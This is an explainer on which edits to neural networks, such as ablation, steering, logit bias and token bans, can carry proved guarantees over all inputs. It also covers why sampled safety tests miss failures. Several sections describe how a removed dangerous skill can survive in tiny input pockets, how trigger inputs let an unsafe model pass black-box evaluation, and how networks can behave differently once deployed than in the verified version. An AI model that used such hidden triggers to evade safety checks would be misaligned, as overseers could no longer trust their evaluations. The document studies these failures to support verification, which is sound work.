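# Which model edits come with guarantees that hold for all inputs

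## What does it mean for an edit to be guaranteed on every input?

Model editing is the practice of changing a trained neural network, or the computation it carries out, without retraining it from scratch. Developers edit models to correct a wrong answer, weaken a bias or remove an ability they consider dangerous. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is hard because, in most architectures, a prediction for one input depends on all of the model's parameters, so a change that fixes one answer can have side effects, or unintended changes, that spoil others.

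An all-input guarantee is a proved statement about an edited model that holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested. Edits are usually checked by running the edited model on test inputs, which doesn't establish what happens on other inputs. How useful a guarantee is depends on which inputs are in the set and what is proved about them. Whether it can be proved depends on how the model computes its answers.

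### From prompt to probabilities

Today's language models are mostly transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a running sum. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. These vectors, one per position in the prompt, are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

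Each layer adds two things to the stream. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prompt. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update of the stream h as

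new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. A final linear layer, the unembedding matrix, turns the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

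The effect of an edit is easy to predict through the additions and the final linear layer, but the attention weights, the feed-forward function and the normalisation are all nonlinear. A vector added in an early layer passes through all three in every later layer, and the result depends on the rest of the prompt. The normalisation acts as a linear map (plus a constant) only if one treats the standard deviation as fixed, as Ferrando and colleagues note, but an edit can change the standard deviation.

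### Kinds of edit

A weight edit changes some of the numbers stored in a network. Sinitsin and colleagues edited an image classifier to give one chosen picture a chosen label. They did this for 1,000 pictures, starting from the original classifier each time. With plain gradient descent, the standard training procedure, a single edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

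Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) reports that ablating just 84 connections between a model's components greatly reduced the toxic text it produced.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes as it runs. *Steer2Edit* (2026) writes this as h ← h + γv, where v is the steering vector and γ sets its strength. For instance, a vector computed from the difference between activations on polite and rude text can make a model more polite. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering one commonly shifts others.

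Some edits depend on a special architecture. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (*Backpack Language Models*, 2023) built a model that gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" and computes its logits from a weighted sum of them. Words such as "CEO" and "nurse" tended to have a sense vector that carried a gender stereotype. Scaling that vector down greatly reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the limited setting they tested.

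The last two kinds act at the end of the computation. A change to the final linear layer alters how the finished vector becomes logits, for example by lowering the logit of one swear word by the same amount on every prompt. An output filter screens the network's answers without changing the network. The filter in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) draws an answer from the model, tests it using a second "guide" model, and draws again if the answer is rejected, up to a fixed number of times.

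### Which inputs a guarantee covers

The narrowest coverage includes only the prompts that were tested. A record of those tests can still be a certificate, meaning a checkable record that supports a stated claim, because others can rerun them. However, it supports a claim about those prompts only. Andric (2025) states this limit in *BlockCert* for error bounds measured on recorded prompts.

A statistical guarantee goes further and covers an average over a stated distribution of inputs. Sinitsin and colleagues defined locality, the property that an edit leaves unrelated inputs unaffected, in terms of the expected rate at which the old and new models disagree on a control set. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) as the number of random trials that suffices to estimate such an average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For one percentage point at 95% confidence,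 that is 18,445 trials. The estimate holds only for the chosen distribution and would not reveal a failure on one prompt in a million.

Verification research mostly works with continuous regions, such as every vector within a given distance of a starting point. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), regions are preferable to isolated points because a stripped-down part of a network may match the whole network at every point tested but stop matching after a tiny perturbation. For language models, however, a continuous region around one prompt may contain no other prompts, because real prompts are isolated points in the space of embedding vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves claims about an edit to a small transformer within such a region, but the smallest possible swap of one token moves the input about 324 times as far as the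 region's radius.

The widest guarantee covers all prompts. Hewitt and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and took sequences of up to 512 tokens, which allows more than 10^2,400 full-length prompts. Nobody can test them all, so such a guarantee has to come from the structure of the computation.

### What a guarantee bounds

A guarantee that covers every input can be one of two kinds. A deviation bound limits how far the edited model's output can differ from the original's. A behavioural claim describes what the edited model does, such as "never gives answer A in this region". *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which compares pairs of networks over a region of inputs, makes a similar distinction between proving that the outputs differ by less than ε and proving that both networks rank the same answer first.

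A deviation bound cannot by itself prove that an edit removed a skill, because it only limits how much the model changes, and the unedited model satisfies every such limit. It can help prove that a skill remains, but only if we also know how far the original model's top token led the runner-up. If that lead was more than 2ε and no logit moves by more than ε, the top token stays on top. To guarantee this for a whole region, the lead must be known for every input in it. Large changes in the logits can also leave the output probabilities unchanged, as when 100 is added to every logit.

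Researchers who derive deviation bounds sometimes state explicitly that the bounds don't guarantee the edited model's behaviour. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) does so for its method of rescaling selected weights. It bounds the resulting change in one layer's output, averaged over prompts, with the inputs to that layer held fixed.

Behavioural claims need a rule that a program can apply to an output, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) call an oracle in *BEAVER*. A list of banned words can serve as one. Harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so any proof about it covers only the rule used in its place.

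### One edit, judged four ways

A small network with ReLUs as its nonlinear function illustrates these distinctions. A ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for all others. A network made of linear steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines the activation pattern of an input as the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern form a flat-sided region where the network follows a single linear formula.

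Take two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

u = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)
v = ReLU(x + y − 1.9)

The score for an unwanted skill is A = 2u + 20v − 1, and the skill is present wherever A is positive. That happens whenever x + y exceeds 1, which is true on half of the square of possible inputs. The edit ablates u, which leaves A = 20v − 1.

A tester divides the square into a 10 by 10 grid and tries the centre of each cell. The largest value of x + y among the 100 centres is 1.9, so v is zero and A is −1 at all of them, and the edit passes. The edit also does well on average, with a mean score of about −0.997 over the whole square. The skill appears on only one input in 800, a rate that a statistical test accurate to one percentage point could not distinguish from zero. Yet the skill survives at the corner x = 1, y = 1, where the neuron v equals 0.1 and the score is +1.

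A proof can identify the failing corner without depending on which inputs happen to be tested. After the edit, the network has two linear pieces. A is −1 where x + y is at most 1.9, and 20(x + y) − 39 where x + y is greater. A linear formula on a flat-sided region reaches its maximum at one of the region's corners, so checking the corners of each piece is enough to cover every input. The same reasoning proves that the skill is gone throughout the smaller square in which neither input exceeds 0.975. A finer grid would have caught this failure, but Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic set of tests suffices in general.

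The ablation changes A by 2u, which never exceeds 3 on the square, so a deviation bound of 3 is guaranteed for all inputs. Yet the largest change occurs at the corner where the skill survives, as the score drops from 4 to 1. Suppose the network also has a wanted skill with score B = 0.02u − 0.01, likewise present wherever x + y exceeds 1. The ablation changes B by at most 0.03, a hundredth of the bound for A, but leaves it at −0.01 everywhere, so the wanted skill is completely gone. Uddin and colleagues make the same objection to deviation bounds in general, that the target skill can survive when the bound is large and damage can occur elsewhere when it is small.

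### Sound, complete and vacuous

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim for a whole region and answers true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every claim it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true claim true. The paper notes that a test that searches for failures and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because it approves every safe model. But it also approves the edit above, so it is not sound, and soundness is the property that matters for safety.

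Checking every corner of every linear piece is both sound and complete, but the number of pieces can double with each added ReLU. Faster verifiers replace exact values with ranges and give up completeness. For example, if two neurons are always equal to each other and vary between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks each neuron's range separately can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, in which the claim is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

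Soundness is also proved for a particular mathematical object, usually the network in exact arithmetic, while deployed models round their numbers. In single precision, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in the verified version and another when deployed.

A sound bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to rule anything out. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, which bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt passes the oracle, starts with vacuous bounds of 0 and 1. Each run of the model can narrow the bounds, and they are valid whenever the user stops.

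Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far guaranteed accuracy falls below actual accuracy as proofs use less computation. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running all 16.8 million possible inputs took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model and gave an average accuracy of 0.9992. A proof that used some knowledge of the model's workings needed about 2^25 operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 0.9531. One of the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed only 0.0000034, or about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, while random guessing would get one in 64 right. Even the 0.9531 bound covers only average accuracy, so it allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers without identifying the inputs that cause them.

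The table sorts guarantees by the inputs they cover and by what they bound. A guarantee in a lower row is not always stronger than the one above it, since a continuous region may be tiny.

| Inputs covered | Bound on how far outputs move | Claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | Andric's error bounds on recorded prompts | Ordinary test results; Wadhwa and colleagues' bounds over all responses to one prompt |
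| A distribution, on average | Asiaee's confidence intervals for the mean discrepancy between two models | Gross and colleagues' proved accuracy |
| A continuous region | Outputs within ε of each other, as in *Revisiting Differential Verification* | Uddin and colleagues' proofs that one skill is gone and another remains |
| All prompts | Limits on logit changes after edits to the final linear layer | The upper limit on an answer's probability in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* |

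## Why can tests on samples not establish such a guarantee?

Uddin and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that no finite set of tests suffices for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. For any finite set of test inputs and any volume, however small, there is a network that passes every test after some of its neurons are ablated but still has the supposedly removed skill in a region smaller than that volume. The region is open, which means that it includes all inputs close enough to any of its points, so it is never just a single input.

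### Hiding a skill between the test points

The proof builds the network explicitly. Suppose there is one input, x, and a tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. No test falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which leaves room for three neurons:

p = ReLU(x − 0.51)
q = ReLU(x − 0.55)
r = ReLU(x − 0.59)

The network combines them into a "tent", T = 50(p − 2q + r). When x is below 0.51, all three neurons are off and T is zero. From 0.51 to 0.55, only p is on, and T climbs to a peak of 2. Then q turns on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so T falls as steeply as it rose and reaches zero at 0.59. r then turns on, the slopes of 50, −100 and 50 cancel, and T stays at zero for every larger x.

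The network also needs an ordinary way to produce the skill. Let m = ReLU(x + 2), which is at least 2 for every input, and let the skill's score be A = m + T − 1. Before the edit, A is at least 1 everywhere, so the skill is always present. Ablating m leaves A = T − 1.

| x | p | q | r | T | A after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (tested) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.53 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
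| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (tested) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.00 (tested) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 | −1 |

All eleven tests return −1, yet the skill remains for inputs between 0.53 and 0.57, which make up 4% of the inputs. This interval can be made arbitrarily narrow by moving the three thresholds closer together and raising the factor of 50.

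Adding 0.55 to the list of tests would catch this network. But under the theorem the network can be chosen after the tests, and another network could have a tent between 0.5 and 0.55. Some finite set of tests can expose the fault in any one faulty network, but no single finite set works for every faulty network.

Uddin and colleagues also give their network a second skill, which depends on a different input and which the tent does not affect. A tester can therefore prove that the edit preserves the second skill for all inputs and still be wrong about the first.

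They carried out this recipe on a network with two inputs. The edited network passed tests on a grid of 201 by 201 points (40,401 tests) and on 300 random inputs. A sound and complete verifier then found an input where the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points 0.002 apart. The tent depends on only one of the two inputs, so the 40,401 grid tests covered only 201 different values of that input.

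### Testers who choose as they go

Corollary 1 of Uddin and colleagues extends the result to testers that use each answer to choose the next query. It covers only deterministic testers, meaning that the same answers always lead to the same next query and the same verdict.

Suppose a tester examines a network from which the skill really is gone, and approves it after finitely many queries. Adding a tent that is zero at every one of those queries leaves the first answer unchanged, so the tester makes the same second query, and so on until it approves the altered network too. The tent only has to be tall enough to lift the score above zero. If the original score was never below −3 and the thresholds are 0.04 apart, any factor above 150 in place of the 50 is enough.

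A deterministic tester of this kind is therefore sound only if it rejects every edit, including the good ones. The corollary does not apply to testers who choose inputs at random or to anyone who reads the weights.

### What random tests establish

Nobody can build a network to avoid test points that haven't been chosen yet, but random tests can still all miss the surviving pocket. If the pocket fills a share δ of the region, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^n. For the 4% pocket above, ten tests all miss about two times in three, and 74 tests all miss less than one time in twenty.

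Random tests would also have done better than the grid on the two-input network. The grid has 200 gaps of 0.002 along each side, so it is 0.4 wide, and the band fills 0.15% of its area. If the 300 random inputs were drawn uniformly from the same area, they had about a 64% chance of missing the band. Two thousand would have had a 95% chance of hitting it, with a twentieth as many tests as the grid. But for any number of random tests, there is a network with a pocket so small that they will almost certainly miss it.

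The same formula also limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be when no test fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Drug safety specialists use this rule too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a trial in which no patient suffers a certain side effect does not show that the drug never causes it, and that the upper limit on the risk is 3/n.

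If two million tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 in a million, which allows up to 1,500 failures a day at a billion daily queries. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion queries would take three billion tests without a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A thousand tests without a failure allow up to three million failures per billion queries.

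Jones and colleagues use a small sample of prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. A language model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it on another attempt. They therefore estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts, on a transformed scale, and extend it to the larger set. In tests on harmful chemical and biological requests, 72% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The method depends on risk rising gradually towards the worst prompts. It would not predict the failure in the tent example, because the score is flat right up to the tent's edge and no test comes close to failing.

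Both the 3/n rule and these forecasts assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A driver in a snowy region encounters snow on almost every trip, so a failure caused by snow would be rare in testing but routine for that driver. Users can also depart from the test distribution deliberately. Someone who learns that x = 0.55 brings back the removed skill can enter it every time and get a failure rate of 100%, however low the ceiling was for random inputs.

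Suppose an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test distribution and at least a share δ of actual use. Srivastava shows that if losses run from 0 to 1 and a trigger raises the unsafe model's expected loss by L, any estimate of risk from m random tests has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for one of the two models. If triggers make up one in a million test inputs and half of all queries in actual use, and L = 1, this lower bound is still about 0.11 after 100,000 tests.

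Choosing tests adaptively doesn't remove the difficulty. Srivastava shows that when the trigger inputs are scattered at random, m queries find one with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. If ε is one in a billion, ten thousand queries find a trigger with probability at most 1 in 100,000. This is a worst case, and a tester who knows something about where failures tend to occur may do much better. Asiaee provides confidence intervals for averages that remain valid even when the tester shifts sampling towards suspected failures.

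### Contrived networks and trained ones

One could object that the theorem relies on a contrived network. The proof constructs the network after the tests are chosen, adding three neurons only to defeat them. In the two-input example, the tent is 0.60 tall and the surviving band is 0.0006 wide, so the tent's slope is about 1,000. There is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network.

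Uddin and colleagues therefore searched for the same kind of failure in networks they had trained in the ordinary way, 80 for each number of inputs from two to five. They found it in three of the 160 networks with four or five inputs and in none of the 160 with two or three. Each of the three edited networks passed tests on a full grid of inputs and on 1,000 random inputs, as well as checks that the other skill remained, but the solver found an input where the removed skill survived. The regions where it survived were so small that two million random draws never hit one.

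These cases show that a network can pass such tests and still fail without being deliberately built to do so. They are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since three cases in 160 is a rate of 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 5%. They also don't show that networks with fewer inputs are safer, because by the 3/n rule, zero cases in 160 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%.

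The networks were also tiny. They took four or five numbers as input, and the paper's two-input toy model has 16 hidden neurons, whereas a language model's residual stream usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position. Edits to language models could leave such pockets at a higher or lower rate. Pockets this small would hardly matter if inputs were random, but people searching for a dangerous skill could use them to get around an edit meant to block it.

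### Using the weights

Tests can form part of a proof if the tester knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose we can prove from the weights that the edited score never changes by more than 50 per unit of x, and that tests 0.04 apart all return −1. Every other input is then within 0.02 of a tested one, so its score is at most −1 + 50 × 0.02 = 0, and the skill is gone everywhere. On the tent network, these 26 tests would include x = 0.56, where the score is +0.5, so they would show that some of the skill remains.

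Outputs at finitely many points don't supply the limit on the slope, known as a Lipschitz constant, so it has to come from the weights or other knowledge of the network. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At 26 values per input, four inputs require about 457,000 tests. The largest transformer that Uddin and colleagues studied has a region with 448 dimensions, which would require more than 10^600 tests.

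Srivastava also argues that reading a model's internals avoids the limits on testing. The theorem for this case assumes that the tester has a probe that detects, better than chance, whether a trigger is active inside the model, and also has random samples of the inputs met in actual use. With those samples, the tester could estimate the average risk from the outputs alone, so the theorem doesn't show that avoiding the limits depends on the probe.

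*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives more direct evidence on a related problem, how to tell apart networks that behave identically but compute their answers differently. More input-output trials don't help distinguish them, but recording internal units gave odds of 20 to 1 within 4 to 53 trials.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) repeats the maxim that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. It adds that verification cannot prove their absence in AI systems either, because nobody can meaningfully analyse the systems' internal structure. That claim is too general, because the solver does such an analysis for small networks.

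### Testing every input

Proposition 3 requires a gap between the test points. If the set of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them leaves no gap, so the tests are a proof. One transformer in Uddin and colleagues' experiments does two separate additions modulo 5, giving the remainder of each sum after division by 5. Its input is four numbers from 0 to 4, so there are 5^4 = 625 possible sequences. The researchers checked the answers to all 625 in exact arithmetic when they certified that an edit preserved one of the additions. The result covers all of those sequences, but they needed a separate proof for the slightly altered embedding vectors around them.

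Tests that leave out even one input can miss a failure that violates the guarantee. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that returns 0 within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever. Testing every input once is also not enough if a model chooses its words at random, because an acceptable answer to a prompt doesn't rule out a bad answer to the same prompt. The tester has to examine the probabilities of the model's answers.

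Gross and colleagues could run their tiny transformers on every possible input. But with the vocabulary of Hewitt and colleagues' models, testing every three-token prompt at a million prompts per second would take about four years, and testing every four-token prompt would take about 200,000 years.

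## What can be guaranteed about edits to the final linear layer?

Edits to the final linear layer are the easiest to prove something about, because only the softmax comes after that layer. The simplest such edit adds a fixed number δ(v) to the logit of each token v, at every step and on every prompt. Several companies offer this as a "logit bias" setting.

### Adding a fixed vector to the logits

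Under the softmax, the log-odds of token a against token b are simply the difference between their logits. After the edit,

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ(a) − δ(b).

The prompt affects only the old log-odds, so the shift is exactly the same on every prompt. In the earlier three-token example, lowering the first logit by 1 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The first token's odds relative to the second fall from 2.7 to 1.0, while the second token's odds relative to the third stay at 2.7.

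Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the bound depends only on the range r = max δ − min δ. If a set of tokens has total probability p, the edit multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by at most e^r. The largest possible gain in probability is tanh(r/4), which occurs when p = 1/(1 + e^(r/2)). The total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, is therefore at most tanh(r/4) on every prompt. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove this bound for general probability distributions and show that it cannot be improved. In the three-token example, r is 1, so the bound is 0.245, and the actual change is 0.243.

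A second measure, the KL divergence, adds up more conveniently over long responses. It is the average of ln(p/p′), where p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after the edit, and the average is taken over the original model's choices. For a logit shift it works out as

KL = ln(average of e^δ) − average of δ.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits this to r²/8. The same limit applies with the two models swapped, since undoing the edit is a shift with the same range. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proves the r²/8 bound for edits that raise the scores of a fixed list of tokens by the same amount. The bound is fairly tight, since for a shift of 2 it is 0.5, and a formula in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives a worst case of 0.47.

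Suppose r = 0.1. For one token, the total variation is at most 0.025 and the KL divergence is at most 0.00125. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which is at most 0.125 for 100 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, or 0.25. So if the original model had a 10% chance of giving some kind of 100-token answer, the edited model has at most a 35% chance. Adding up the total variation bounds for each token would instead give 2.5, which is vacuous because no probability can change by more than 1.

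In general this bound is r√n/4 for n tokens, so it becomes vacuous at (4/r)² tokens.

| Range r | Total variation, one token | KL divergence, one token | Length at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 1,600 tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 64 tokens |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 16 tokens |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.5 | 4 tokens |

For rare outcomes, a bound on ratios is more useful. The edit can multiply any token's probability by at most e^r, so at r = 0.1 it can multiply the probability of a 100-token response by at most e^10, or about 22,000. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance before the edit therefore stays below 2.3%, while the previous bound would allow 25%.

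In practice, the distribution over whole responses can change a lot. Zhao and colleagues watermark text by raising the logits of a randomly chosen half of the vocabulary by 2. Human raters gave watermarked and ordinary text almost the same average score (3.665 and 3.660 out of 5). Yet a detector that counts the boosted tokens distinguished watermarked from ordinary 200-token texts almost perfectly, which would be impossible if the two distributions were close.

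All these bounds assume that the model samples from its softmax probabilities. Sampling at temperature T first divides the logits by T, so r becomes r/T. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the top token, even a tiny shift in the logits can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, and that can change the rest of the response.

A fixed shift is predictable because it ignores context, but this also limits what it can do. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one shift for the whole vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. The shift raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%, mostly by favouring the layout, digits and stopping cues of correct solutions. It could not supply a missing step of reasoning. Because a fixed shift ignores context, one that lowers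 the log-odds of "poison" in instructions for a murder lowers them by the same amount in first-aid advice.

### Banning a token

Setting a token's δ to minus infinity makes r infinite, so the bounds above no longer limit the change. If the model gave the token probability m on a given prompt, the edit redistributes exactly m among the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. But the edit does guarantee that the model never generates the token on any prompt, because e^−∞ is zero. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) uses a large negative number instead, which makes a token very unlikely but still possible.

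The same word can be written with different tokens, so banning one token does not ban the word. To block "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", *CALM* (2026) lists 60 strings that differ in capitals, leading spaces and the number of m's. When a string takes several tokens, the method targets the last one, and only if the others have just appeared. The model can still use spellings that are not on the list. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example in which changing the capitals in a short sentence replaces almost all of its tokens. A model might also build a banned word from smaller tokens, since *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models cope well with unusual splits of familiar text. A program can prevent this by checking the decoded characters and blocking any token that would complete a banned string. The string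 then never appears in the output for any prompt, but misspellings and synonyms still can.

Even if an edit guarantees that a model never produces certain words, the model can still express their meaning in other words. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked about 30 words, such as "wait" and "maybe", that reasoning models often use when they reconsider an answer. The two models they tested could still check and revise their work. With the words blocked, the larger model's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that other tokens can start the necessary reflections when "wait" is blocked. Banning the name of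 a dangerous chemical would have the same limitation, because a model can describe the chemical without naming it.

### Changing the output matrix

Each row of the output (unembedding) matrix belongs to one token, and the token's logit is the dot product of its row w with the normalised final vector x. Adding Δw to the row changes the logit by Δw · x, which depends on the prompt. A bound on this change that holds for every prompt therefore requires a limit on the length of x.

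Normalisation supplies one. Many recent models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which skips the step of subtracting the mean. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. After the division, a vector with d entries has length √d, or slightly less if the model adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The gains can stretch it by at most the largest gain in absolute value, g. Since a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths,

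change in logit ≤ ‖Δw‖ × √d × g.

With d = 4,096, a row change of length 0.01 and a largest gain of 1, the logit moves by at most 0.01 × 64 × 1 = 0.64. No other logit changes, so r is at most 0.64, and the earlier bounds limit the change for each token to 0.16 in total variation and 0.051 in KL divergence. If the largest gain were 10, the logit bound would be 6.4. Multiplying each entry of Δw by its own gain before measuring the length gives a tighter bound, because a large gain then matters only where the row changed. If several rows change, r is at most √d × g times the largest distance between any two row changes, where an unchanged row has a change of zero.

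The change reaches the bound only when x points along Δw. If x pointed in a random direction, the change would typically be about 0.01, which is 64 times smaller than the bound. But the final vectors of a trained model are not random, so we can infer little from this about the worst prompt.

The bound also doesn't determine the direction of the change. Reversing x reverses the sign of Δw · x, so no row change lowers a token's logit for every possible x. Setting the whole row to zero fixes the logit at 0, which may be higher than the logits of many other tokens, so this doesn't remove the token either.

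Some models tie their embeddings, using one matrix both to look up input tokens and to compute logits. An edit to a token's row then also changes the vector that enters the first layer whenever the token appears in the text. That change passes through every attention and feed-forward block, where the bound doesn't apply. The bound still holds as long as the token hasn't appeared in the prompt or the response so far. Developers can avoid the problem by making a separate copy of the matrix for the output and editing only that.

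A vector added just before the normalisation has no fixed effect at all. Take d = 2, gains of 1 and an added vector of (1, 0):

| Vector before the edit | Normalised | Normalised after adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 100) | (0, 1.41) | (0.01, 1.41) |
| (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−0.5, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

The same addition can have a large effect, almost none or none at all, or it can reverse the vector. A logit can still change by at most 2 × √d × g times the length of its row, because both normalised vectors have length at most √d × g. With d = 4,096, gains of 1 and a row of length 1, this lets a logit change by up to 128, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Steering vectors added at earlier layers must also pass through more nonlinear steps.

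### Models with named concepts before the final layer

Some models are built so that the final layer's inputs have names. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each of a set of human-chosen concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores. Suppose a bird classifier computes

cardinal = 3 × (red feathers) + 1 × (crest),

with both concept scores between 0 and 1. Cutting the first weight from 3 to 1.5 lowers the result by at most 1.5 on every photograph. A sparse final layer, in which most weights are zero, gives even stronger statements. If "webbed feet" has zero weight for cardinals, no change to that score can affect the cardinal result.

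These guarantees cover only the step from the concept scores to the answer. An ordinary neural network computes those scores from the photograph, and there is no proof that the "red feathers" score is high when the bird is red. The score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, a failure known as concept leakage.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. According to the developer's release page, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, it has about 33,000 known concepts, learned from labelled text, and about 100,000 that the model discovered during training. The model splits its final vector h into three parts:

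h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

Each concept contributes its own learned vector, multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. Because the output layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual. If K is a concept's vector and w is a token's row in the output matrix, removing the concept changes that token's logit by at most |K · w| on every prompt. The range of K · w over the vocabulary gives r, and the bounds on probabilities follow from r.

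The exactness is little evidence of understanding, because the residual is defined as whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. An edit must also keep the residual at its old value, since recomputing it after deleting a concept would add the deleted part back. Madsen and colleagues train the model to keep the residual small and to make the known and unknown parts uncorrelated, but training doesn't guarantee either property. Information about a deleted concept can survive in the residual, in the unknown concepts or in other known ones. Small neural networks compute the concept activations from h, so there is no guarantee here either about which concepts a prompt activates.

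Steerling-8B suppresses a concept by combining two edits. The first subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token whose logit the concept raises, so the bounds for fixed shifts cover it. Madsen and colleagues leave the other tokens' logits unchanged, because subtracting the concept's whole effect would raise some of them. For a concept about academic publishing, subtracting the whole effect raised the logits of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The second edit pushes the model's activations away from the concept at earlier layers, so the bounds don't cover the two edits together.

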